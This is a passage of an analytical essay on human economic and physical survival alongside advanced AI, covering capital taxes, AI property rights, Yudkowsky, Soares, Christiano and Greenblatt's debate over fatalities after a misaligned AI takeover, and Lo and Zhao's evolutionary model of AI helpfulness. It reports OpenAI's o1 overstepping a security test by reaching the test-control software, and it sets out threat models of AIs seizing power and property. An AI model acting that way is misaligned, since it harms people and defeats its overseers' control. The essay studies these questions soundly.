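Trammell and Patel propose that countries jointly impose a steep tax on capital, because robot factories could move to wherever taxes were lowest, even to international waters or space. They hope ordinary people would remain strong enough to insist on it. People who are no longer needed for production may still be able to cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses, and could perhaps demand a say on that basis. A reader replied, more convincingly, that such viruses are much more dangerous to people than to data centres, so a government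 run largely by machines would have little to fear from them and good reason to keep its human population small and closely watched.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero, which he calls a "knife-edge" case. Capital can outgrow labour without limit only if its return always exceeds what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, plus the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Rapid progress raises that cost by making last year's AI obsolete. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60% or 70%, and a heavy tax on capital would hurt workers who still need machines to work with.

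Albrecht is right that a rising share need not reach 100%. He is less convincing in saying that labour would be worthless if machines could substitute for it perfectly, because the workers in Restrepo's model are perfectly replaceable and still earn what it would cost to replace them. Whether people can eat also depends on total income and the price of food. One percent of a vast income might support everyone in luxury, while 30% might not be enough if food became very expensive. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of world income, but expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories one day fill the available space. People who owned no land would then be in the position that Epoch AI describes.

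In *Dos Capital* (2026), the blogger Zvi accepts that the conclusion about inequality follows from the premises of the essay he is answering, but he disputes those premises, including the assumption that humans will keep owning the capital. He argues that if AIs can own property, they will invest better than people do and legally end up with almost all of it. If they can't, doing business will be very awkward in an economy that AIs run. He cares much less about inequality among humans, because a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort if someone could still collect it.

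### Bankruptcy and exile in *Accelerando*

The British novelist Charles Stross had imagined this kind of lawful ruin twenty years earlier in *Accelerando* (2005), which grew out of his time as a programmer at a fast-growing company in the dot-com boom. The novel follows three generations of the Macx family through the twenty-first century, and Stross takes property law as seriously as Hanson does.

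At the start of *Accelerando*, Manfred Macx lives very well without money by inventing things and giving the patents away to people who then look after him. An AI phones him in Amsterdam and asks him to help it defect. It is afraid of copyright lawyers, and remarks that no cereal company can repossess a human's intestine for digesting unlicensed food. Whoever owns a digital mind's parts could end its life by taking them back.

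In *Accelerando*, Manfred's daughter Amber travels to another star as an upload while another copy of her stays home, marries, has a son and goes bankrupt. When the travelling Amber returns after about 28 years, the son she has never met sues her for maintenance. The law makes each copy of a person liable for the others' debts, because people had been dying temporarily to escape their creditors. It also charges compound interest for the whole time she was away, to stop people from outlasting their debts by travelling at near light speed. Each rule is sensible enough, but together they leave her unable to afford a body.

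Late in *Accelerando*, humans and human-like uploads are refugees in floating cities on Saturn. The inner planets have been turned into computers for the "Vile Offspring", minds descended partly from automated companies. The Offspring trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which no human can join without altering their mind so much that little of the person is left. The refugees expect the Offspring to want Saturn's matter too, and some of the refugees eventually escape to another star.

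In a comment that Akarinohon quotes, Stross says that horrible things are happening in the background of *Accelerando*. Competition has gone so far that people cannot keep up, and have become "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource – like the dodo". Readers can miss this and think the book is cheerful, because the Macxes are clever and witty and keep finding a way out.

Stross offers no model of how this would happen, and his lawyers and bailiffs are partly satire, but he identifies a weakness in the case for living on property. Courts protect owners against theft but do much less for owners who sign a bad contract, misunderstand a tax or buy what a cleverer party wants to sell. Hanson's retired humans could reduce this risk by holding a broad mix of shares and trading as little as possible. They would still have to trust somebody to tell them which shares existed, and every competent adviser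 would think faster than they do.

### Crumbs from the table

A short story by the American writer Ted Chiang is about living alongside superior minds without the economic threat. Published in the scientific journal *Nature*, it takes the form of an editorial from a future journal that has received no reports of original research for 25 years (Chiang, 2000). "Metahumans", produced by a gene therapy given before the brain starts to form, now make all the discoveries. They share their findings by "digital neural transfer", a direct link between brains that ordinary people cannot use. Journals for humans print translations of this work that baffle even the most brilliant readers.

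Some human scientists have left the field. Others interpret metahuman work, much as scholars interpret ancient texts. They decipher old publications, take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and study metahuman laboratories from a distance. They use a metahuman detector they do not understand to measure the odd neutrino signature of a large collider under the Gobi Desert.

The editorial says that these humans' "economy of abundance" shows no sign of competition with metahumans, and that human culture will probably survive well into the future. Parents can refuse the higher level for their children, and almost all do, because a metahuman child who uses the link becomes incomprehensible to them. Adults have no way to reach that level. The editor hopes that human research might one day find a gradual way, since metahumans might never think to look for one.

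This is roughly what Restrepo means when he says that people would not be missed. The scientists do difficult work that adds to what humans know, but metahuman science would continue unchanged if they stopped. The editor ends by reminding readers that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans "were no smarter than we", which is true, though it is sad that the editor needs to say it. Chiang also takes the story's abundance for granted and does not explain who owns the land or why metahumans leave it to people who contribute so little to their economy.

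### Would stronger minds honour human titles?

Hanson gave his answer in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, most preferred weak, stupid ones that would stay below them in status. Hanson compares the choice to picking a country to retire in. A sensible person would look for friends, low prices and safety from robbers, and would not worry much about how the inhabitants answered surveys about their values. He argues that if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with us, humans could live on their "retirement income" for a very long time. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he adds that older generations could pay younger ones under contract to preserve particular loyalties.

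*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that shared values would be worth far more than trade. Anyone can buy things from the world economy, but they would be much better off if its main goal were to please them. This is a good reason to want an AI that cares about people, though Hanson could reply that workable law may be easier to get. Lawrence and Hanna, the programmers in Williams's and Iceman's stories, both tried to build such an AI, and neither got what they wanted.

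A law protects humans only if stronger minds have some reason to keep it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from a calculation in which a strong party robs a weak one whenever the property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the owner would have produced. By that calculation, humans who produce almost nothing would be robbed. But it leaves out what other owners would conclude from the robbery, which is the basis of the blogger Guive's argument in *The case for AI property rights*.

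Guive asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of property and could not defend itself. His main answer is that people would no longer feel their own property was safe, so they would stop working and investing. Russia's economy collapsed when the Bolsheviks abolished most private property after 1918, and Lenin soon retreated from the policy. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to seize humans' property, even if humans did no work, because any of the AIs might be next.

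Guive therefore wants to give AIs property rights. So do the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026), who argue that under present law humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In an interview on episode 44 of AXRP (2025), Salib explains that rights to make contracts, own property and sue would give AIs something to lose. Guive notes that this argument assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. If wages fall as far as Epoch AI expects, there would be little human labour worth buying, and the case for AI property rights would have to rest on Guive's own argument.

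He names three exceptions to his version. A single AI that outgrew everyone else would have no fellow owners to alarm. AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property law to keep the peace among themselves. AIs might also agree to respect one another's property and nobody else's. Guive thinks all three are unlikely if AI develops gradually, and puts the chance of a runaway explosion in software at 5% to 10%. Gradual development looks somewhat less certain now than when he wrote in January 2026, because AI does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

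Those who think that law follows power find this approach naive. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky, who compares human property claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The comparison is unfair to Hanson and Guive, because AIs, unlike the sea, would own property and have neighbours to worry about. Zvi's own objection is stronger. He expects AIs to take human property while still respecting each other's, as rulers have often done to rich but powerless groups.

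Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. Other landowners kept investing, and many bought the land from the Crown and keenly defended their new titles. Monks were easy to tell apart from everyone else, so other landowners could see them lose their land without expecting to be next. Humans would be at least as easy to tell apart from AIs.

Guive replies that most obvious divisions between groups never lead to war, and that a man who sells ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon even though Amazon could easily outwit him. He thinks a powerful society is most likely to seize everything from a weak one when the two meet suddenly and share no laws, as when Europeans reached Tasmania around 1800. If humans and AIs had built up companies and debts together over decades, it would be harder to take from one without harming the other.

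That argument seems right for the early years, when a pension fund might have human and AI members and a raid on it would hurt both. It becomes less persuasive as human wealth shrinks to a small, separate holding that AIs no longer depend on. Such a holding would be so small that it was hardly worth stealing, but its owners would then be relying on the AIs' indifference or goodwill. Most of Henry's monks were similarly dependent on the Crown, which gave them pensions and decided how large they were.

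## Would an indifferent superintelligence leave the Earth alone?

People who own too little to be worth robbing might hope that superintelligences would ignore them. Space holds vastly more matter and energy than the Earth, so a superintelligence could take nearly everything and still leave humans where they are. Even a slight regard for people might then be enough to save them. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this reasoning is a dangerous mistake. Some other researchers who also fear AI think it is partly right.

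People debating this often conflate three questions: whether any humans would survive, how many, and in what condition. If a superintelligence kept a thousand people alive in a shelter and let everyone else die, humanity would not be extinct, but more than 99.9999% of people would be dead. The survivors might live well or miserably.

### A hole in the shell

The Earth has a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres and lies at a distance d of 150 million kilometres from the Sun. At that distance, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth blocks a disc of area πr². The Earth's share of the light is therefore πr² ÷ 4πd², or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

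In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky supposes that a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). If it left a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth, it would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave the gap merely because the loss is small, just as Arnault would not send you $77 merely because he would hardly miss it.

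Arnault does pay for things he cares about. In 2019 his family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame. Yudkowsky's comparison allows for this, since he says that Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", and that almost everything depends on that condition. Random generosity would not help either, because at $77 each Arnault would run out of money before he had bought three billion things, and there are far more things than that to buy. Nor can humans count on comparative advantage to let them trade for sunlight, because a superintelligence could probably get more from using $77 worth of sunlight itself than from anything humans could offer in exchange.

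The equivalent sum may also be higher than $77. Because the Earth moves, a stationary shell would need a gap along the Earth's entire orbit, which would let out about 0.004% of the sunlight. The same share of Arnault's wealth would be about $7 million. The loss would be smaller if the shell's collectors turned aside as the Earth passed.

Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that cared about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

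He is right about complete indifference. A mind that gains nothing from our survival has no reason to give up even a tiny amount of resources for it. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". But the size of the universe matters if a superintelligence cares about us slightly, because its concern then has to outweigh only a small loss of resources.

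### Would it want that much?

A superintelligence with modest ambitions would not build a Dyson sphere, but Yudkowsky argues that no company would stop developing AI after building such an AI. In his example, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

He also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network and found that it could reach the software controlling the test programs. It used that software to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text.

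This shows that o1 was persistent, but not that it wanted unlimited resources, since it had nothing more to gain once it had the text. Yudkowsky's deeper argument is that an AI's goals will probably have many parts, and that it may always be able to achieve one of them a little better with more energy. A single ambitious AI among many might also be enough. Ryan Greenblatt is much more hopeful about survival, but in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) he agrees that even if only some AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the others fight them or reach a deal.

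### The price of a delay

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives two more reasons why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone. The AI could burn plants and animals for fuel, and humans who had built one superintelligence might build another that threatened it.

In a comment under Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Another commenter thought an AI society could easily assign several superintelligent guards to every human, which would deal with the risk of a rival.

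Christiano thought the by-products of rapid industrial growth were a more likely danger than a Dyson sphere. Factories that multiplied as fast as possible could wreck the climate long before anyone had enclosed the Sun. He guessed that keeping the planet habitable would delay this growth by closer to a month than a year.

A delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. That share is less than half the share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth, but three galaxies can contain hundreds of billions of stars.

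The answer depends partly on which of these figures an AI would consider. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader argued that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's money on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. An AI that placed a small value on the Earth might likewise choose the galaxies every time. Another reader estimated that the matter one person needs for a comfortable life could, at the limits of physics, do as much computing in a second as all of today's computers in three billion years.

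Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI is willing to give up a small share of its resources no matter how much it could do with that share. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The peach argument works against an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged, but not against one that respects whoever is already there. Nobody knows which kind of AI current training methods would produce.

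### A small amount of kindness

Christiano thinks an AI might well have a little kindness. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Human preferences are a jumble, and if an AI's are too, some small part of them could easily concern the civilization that built it.

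He has also pointed out that AIs learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and that developers reward them for appearing kind. Humans evolved some kindness without anyone intending it, so an AI might still have some kindness even if developers failed to give it the goals they intended.

Soares thinks human kindness depends on too many accidents for a superintelligence to be likely to share it. In his essay *Niceness is unnatural*, he calls the way humans became kind "chock full of detail", and expects that a very different mind, shaped by different details, would end up far from anything we would recognize as nice. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same accidents, arguing that if ten unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have some things of their own that do the same.

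Soares and Christiano both reason from a single example, so neither inference is strong. But Soares needs stronger evidence, because he has to show that kindness will be almost entirely absent, while Christiano only has to show that a trace of it is likely. Christiano wrote that he could see the odds falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

A better objection, from Soares, is that an AI might care about something close to people without caring about people. He does not count it as survival if an AI replaces us with an improved imitation. He notes that humans who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which would change nature a great deal.

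Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in the online supplement to their book. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* rejects the idea that an AI with a taste for art would keep humans around to make it. As a simpler example, human faces are fairly symmetrical, but an AI that wanted symmetry could presumably get more of it from crystals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI with most of our values could still bring about a future we would hate. For example, an AI that cared about everything good except novelty might fill the future with one excellent day, repeated forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to build that particular AI, since engineers who could do so would almost surely know how to avoid the mistake.

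Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to what the other party wants. Someone trying to help an animal will usually stop and try something else if they see that it hates the help. Soares doubts that an AI's concern would take this form, but during their exchange he became somewhat more open to the possibility that an AI would keep and alter people instead of killing them.

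### How many would die

Greenblatt estimates that if AIs working against their developers' intentions had seized practically all power, about half of the people now living would die, with a 25% chance that everyone would. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, but they usefully separate three causes of death.

| Cause | How it kills people | Greenblatt's estimate |
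|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | Machines boil the oceans, use up living things for energy or take the planet apart. | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including a 15% chance of extinction |
| The takeover itself | AIs kill people to gain or keep power, or fail to gain it and kill many in the attempt. | About 25% of people die on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, if industrial growth has not already killed everyone |
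| A wish to kill or alter people | Training leaves an AI with preferences about humans that are fatal to them. | 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the remaining cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so across all cases he expects around half of people to die on average.

A little kindness in AIs would protect people mainly against industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. This gives about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and works. It could fail if the AIs were impatient, or if they were racing one another and none could slow down without falling behind. They might also never act on it. Greenblatt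 observes that people and organizations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take very little.

The same slight motive would do little to restrain an AI that was still fighting for power. An AI only somewhat more capable than humanity has much more to fear from us than one that already controls the solar system, and it might see a deadly virus as the safest way to win. Greenblatt takes some comfort from human coups, which often kill surprisingly few people. Readers of his notes replied that a general who seizes a country wants a population to rule, and an AI may not.

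Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A few days' delay would matter very little to a society of AIs in the long run, but in a war, a few days or any resources taken from humans could be decisive for one of them. Soares doesn't expect long fights, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, fewer people would die in a struggle between AIs, and everyone's survival would depend on one AI's goals.

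Greenblatt has revised his estimates considerably. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people, which he later edited down to about 20%. While discussing his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to 35%, and the chance of something like extinction to 25%. He also gave only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to use even one ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive.

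Levin discusses the notes in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) and is much more pessimistic, expecting about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. One of his reasons is that a misaligned AI may not measure its losses in galaxies at all. For example, a discovery in physics might overturn its understanding of the world and lead it to kill people even if doing so greatly harmed it.

Levin's overall forecast is less gloomy than his 89% figure alone, since he also gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people. The two figures are consistent if that 63% includes practically no takeovers. That would mean he thinks an AI is very unlikely to seize power and let nearly everybody live, which Greenblatt considers quite possible. Neither has evidence that could settle the matter. One reader of Greenblatt's notes wondered whether we know enough to put a number on it. That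 doubt is reasonable, but the list of causes is useful without the numbers.

### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that did not care about humans might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that it could meet aliens who would pay for humans to survive. An AI that expected such an offer would have a reason to preserve humans in advance, much as Barak thought a prudent mind would conserve other species in case they turned out to be useful.

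Matolcsi works out a stranger version. Suppose humans build a superintelligence that shares their aims, and then settle a large part of the universe. They could then run many simulations of worlds in which a hostile AI has just taken over. If the simulated AI changed its own code so that it would never harm the people on its Earth, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets.

A real AI that had just seized power could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. By sparing the Earth, it would give up one planet if its world was real and gain ten if its world was simulated. An AI that wanted as many planets as possible should therefore spare us if it put the chance of being in such a simulation above one in eleven. It would have to change its code to commit itself to this before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. Writers on decision theory call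 this "acausal trade", because the two sides never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other would do.

If sparing the Earth delayed the AI's expansion, the AI would give up more than one planet, so the humans would have to offer it a larger reward. Matolcsi thinks they could still do this with less than one part in ten million of their resources.

Soares replied that the humans who pay have to exist somewhere. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, they might live in other branches of our own history. But giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't mean thinking that humans succeed in 20% of the branches. The difficulty of the problem may lead to the same outcome in nearly all of them. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, humans would survive in so few branches that they could offer everything they owned and still struggle to buy back a single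 star.

Matolcsi finds such odds hard to believe, because illnesses, wars and elections all affect how AI develops. He adds that if the outcome were so fixed, Soares's own work could have almost no effect on it. Soares agrees that 75 lucky tosses would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, since different people would then be born. But survivors from a history that split off so long ago would have a huge number of other doomed worlds to rescue besides ours. AIs elsewhere might also outbid them for the planet in order to have it turned into staples.

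The survivors might not want to give up the planets they promised, either. Matolcsi says he would, and hopes he will still feel bound by his promise once he is safe and ten planets seem a lot to give up. Another commenter compared this to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi's scheme works only if the AI takes arguments about simulations seriously and our descendants keep a demanding promise to people they can never meet. The scheme is a fair reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, which is mostly how he uses it, but it would be a poor plan to rely on.

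### Wolves, bees and orangutans

In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of geladas, which are baboon-like monkeys, and mostly leave the young ones alone. The wolves catch rodents more easily there than alone. Beekeepers house bees, protect them from disease, and take their honey. Both examples show that a dangerous species can live beside a weaker one for a long time without any agreement. But the wolves and the beekeepers get food from the arrangement, so these are cases of the dependence Butler had in mind, and they give no reason to think that a species with nothing to provide would be safe.

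Cows are a similar case. Soares argues that a big reason people still keep them is that nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that the number of cows may collapse once laboratories can grow meat. He also mentions that cars replaced horses, but accepts that the remaining horses are here because some people like them, so the example supports both sides.

The closest comparison to an indifferent superintelligence is how people treat animals whose land they want. Companies that clear forest for palm oil have nothing against orangutans, but they destroy the orangutans' homes, so a stronger species can do terrible harm without hostility. The comparison is weaker evidence that no humans would survive, since orangutans still exist, partly because some people pay to protect them.

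Superintelligences would be far richer than humans, so protecting a weaker species would take a much smaller share of what they had. But they would also be better at finding uses for all the land and energy available, which would give them more reason not to leave any of it alone.

### In what condition

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627. Its domestic descendants now number more than a billion, but people raise most of them for milk or meat, so their survival as a group doesn't show that they live well.

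The ways of keeping humans alive that take the fewest resources might also be the ones humans would like least. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth as it is would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Moving people into shelters while the AI wrecked the planet would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about us could choose to keep us only as uploads.

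People disagree about whether being uploaded by an AI would count as survival. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death only if the person would still object after thinking it over. Soares expects most people to call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and ran copies of their brains later. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* added that an AI hoping to sell us to aliens would do best to store the copies without running them, because that would suit the widest range of buyers. Another reader suspected that many religious people would rather die than be uploaded and traded to an alien zoo.

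Even an AI that tried to give people exactly what they wanted could leave them badly off. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has written a series of fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants, doing what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts. In one, the humans never develop a theory of infectious disease, and when a particularly bad disease strikes, they don't know what to do.

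## An evolutionary model of humans and AI: Lo and Zhao, 2026

People would be safer beside a superintelligence that needed them than beside an indifferent one. Samuel Butler expected machines to be kind to us because they would need us. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who study finance at MIT, test this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) with a mathematical model that treats helping humans as a kind of insurance. The model suggests that needing humans can make machines helpful, but only if humans rescue helpful machines more often than others and the machines cannot easily rescue themselves.

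The model works by natural selection. A behavior becomes common if the AIs with that behavior leave more copies. The AIs therefore don't have to like people or plan anything, and they don't have to be superintelligent either.

### Lineages, failures and rescues

The model's basic unit is an "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI. Instances with the same inherited behaviour form a lineage, such as a family of models from one company. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 pass in one human generation. An instance's offspring are the instances that its earnings pay for in the next cycle.

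In each cycle, an instance can put all its earnings into making more instances or spend a fraction c of its earnings on a service to humans, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour "aligned", but "helpful" is plainer. A lineage passes on f, the share of its instances that help.

Occasionally a failure hits all the instances at once, since they may share the same trained model, power supply and data centres. The probability of such a failure in any one AI generation is p. To show how many copies can rely on one system, Lo and Zhao mention the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran together in September 2026 on a famous problem about the flow of fluids.

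After a failure, humans restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they restore only the helpful instances. If s is one half, they are equally likely to restore either kind. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its instances without human help.

### Why a mixture can beat pure growth

Suppose a failure comes once in 20 generations on average, and helping takes 10% of an instance's earnings. In an ordinary generation, an unhelpful instance leaves 2 offspring and a helpful one leaves 1.8. AIs cannot repair themselves, and after a failure humans restore every helpful instance and no others. The last column of the table shows the factor by which a lineage grows over 20 generations with exactly one failure.

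| Share of instances that help | Offspring in an ordinary generation | Offspring after a failure | Average offspring | Growth over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 1.90 | Wiped out |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.83 | About 98,900 times |
| All | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.76 | About 70,800 times |

The purely growing lineage has the most offspring on average, but it dies out at the first failure. The average is misleading because growth multiplies across generations, so a single generation with no offspring ends the lineage. The fully helpful lineage is safe but puts more into protection than it needs to.

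Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest compounded growth over the long run. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the growth rate per generation is the expected logarithm of offspring:

growth rate = p × log(offspring after a failure) + (1 − p) × log(offspring in an ordinary generation)

This is 0.575 for the half-helpful lineage, 0.558 for the fully helpful one, and minus infinity for the one that never helps.

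The mixture can grow more even when failures are less deadly. If each lineage could restore a fifth of its instances by itself, one with 31% of its instances helping would multiply about 147,000-fold over the same 20 generations, compared with about 105,000-fold for the purely growing lineage.

For the numbers in the table, Lo and Zhao simulated six lineages of equal starting size over 200 AI generations. The share of helpful instances in each lineage ranged from none to all. The lineage with no helpful instances vanished at the first failure. A run of failures temporarily favoured the most helpful lineages, but the lineage in which half the instances were helpful eventually became the most common.

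The same reasoning applies to animals. If all the birds of one kind nest in a valley, a flood can destroy every nest, but birds that scatter their nests lose only some. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012), Brennan and Lo used an earlier model of this type to explain why people often make decisions that seem random and poor.

### Needing humans is not enough

If humans only rescue AIs and don't reward them at other times, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

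f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)x/r

where r is 2s − 1, which measures how strongly humans favour helpful instances, and x is the AIs' capacity to repair themselves divided by the humans' capacity to restore them. If the result is below zero, no instances help, and if it is above one, they all do.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when failures are common and falls when helping is more burdensome. The other two terms reduce the reason to help. The second is the rescue that unhelpful instances receive by mistake, and the third is the repair that AIs can do for themselves.

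When humans choose at random which AI instances to rescue, no instances help humans, however badly AIs need them. This is the main flaw in Butler's argument. A steam engine that kept its stoker healthy by treating him well would also keep him fit to stoke other engines, so it would bear the whole burden of his care and gain no advantage over its rivals.

Humans must therefore tell helpful AIs from unhelpful ones with an accuracy greater than

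s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + x) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

With a 2% chance of failure per generation and a 10% cost of helping, the minimum is about 86%, even if AIs cannot repair themselves. If their own repair capacity is a tenth of the human one, the minimum rises to about 93%.

The corresponding limit on self-repair is

x_max = rp / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With the same 2% and 10%, AIs in the model may stop helping once they can do about 20% of their own repairs if humans never make a mistake, or about 6% if humans are 90% accurate. That is long before they could do without people, whereas Butler expected machines to stay kind until they could reproduce by themselves.

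Humans can also reward helpful AIs in ordinary times with data, hardware or money. If B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings, selection favours helping all the time once rB is at least c. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% of earnings covers a 10% cost. Rewards work even when failures are very rare and AIs repair themselves, so they are a more dependable incentive than rescue. But humans would have to keep providing rewards worth a fixed share of AI earnings. If human wages become as small a part of the economy as Restrepo expects, people could afford this only by owning a great deal of property.

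### How AIs stop needing rescue

A lineage could spend its earnings on repairing itself instead of on helping humans. Each unit it spends on helping yields rh/c units of rescue, where h is the human capacity to restore an instance. If humans are 95% accurate, helping takes 10% of earnings and h is 1, each unit yields nine units of rescue. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than nine, the lineage stops helping altogether. The change is abrupt because the lineage still benefits from insurance against failure, but self-repair now provides more of it per unit spent. Lo and Zhao plotted this switch from the formula and from a simulation of 100,000 AI generations with 4,930 failures.

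Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without better technology. Ten human repair crews might look after a thousand instances well but could do little for a billion. Lo and Zhao ran a simulation with fixed total human repair capacity, a 5% chance of failure, a 10% cost, 98% accuracy and 1.5 offspring in an ordinary generation. When lineages could restore half their instances unaided, the AI population kept growing and helping eventually disappeared for good. When they could restore only three in ten thousand, failures repeatedly reduced the population, and helping returned each time.

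### Why people may stop rewarding helpful AIs

Telling helpful AIs from unhelpful ones takes time and money, and other people share the benefits. If helpful AIs keep a city's water clean, a resident who checks which AIs deserve rescue drinks the same water as a neighbour who never checks. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to leave others to provide it.

In the model, some humans are careful and others restore AIs at random, and children inherit their parents' habit. The careful humans' advantage in growth is

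q × E × f × b − k

where q is the share of the AIs' help that only careful people receive, E is the strength of AI's influence on human life, b is the benefit of helpful AI activity and k is the cost of being careful. E rises with the number of AIs per person. If everyone shares the help equally, q is zero and careful people die out. Helpful AIs then disappear as well.

If careful people do receive something extra, the outcome depends on how many there are at the start. AIs have no reason to help if there are too few, so being careful brings no benefit. With enough careful people, AIs become more helpful, being careful brings more benefit, and the habit spreads. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, starting from the same share of careful people, the habit died out when the number of AIs per person grew by about 2% per human generation and spread to everyone when it grew by about 22%.

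People can also insure themselves against an AI breakdown by keeping the ability to manage without AI, but they have fewer offspring in ordinary times if they do. Selection favours choosing independence in a proportion equal to the chance of a breakdown divided by the share of offspring lost. If the chance is 3% per human generation and independence reduces a person's offspring by 30%, people will choose independence only a tenth of the time. Lo and Zhao compare the result to "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence that nobody decides on.

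Greater reliability therefore gives AIs less reason to help humans, and gives humans less reason to stay able to cope alone. Engineers are right to prevent failures, but doing so would weaken the mechanism that this model relies on.

### Some help, but not enough

Selection favours whatever amount of helping is best for AI lineages, which may be less than humans need. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster and that unhelpful activity makes it grow more slowly or shrink:

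human growth = g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

Here g is the rate at which humans would grow without AI, and d is the harm from unhelpful activity. As AIs multiply, E approaches its maximum, E_max. Human growth then stays positive only if the helpful share exceeds

f_req = (d − g/E_max) / (b + d)

If E has no maximum and unhelpful activity does as much harm as helpful activity does good, at least half of all instances must help. But under the formula for f*, rescue alone can never raise the helpful share above p/c, which is a fifth when the chance of failure is 2% and the cost is 10%. If the AI population could outgrow humans without their support, humans would then decline towards extinction even though AIs still helped them a fifth of the time.

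To see how often the favoured share would be large enough, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. They assumed that AIs could not repair themselves, which is favourable to humans.

| What they changed | Draws in which enough AIs help |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the original ranges | 2.4% |
| Lower share needed for human survival (2–20% instead of 10–90%) | 5.5% |
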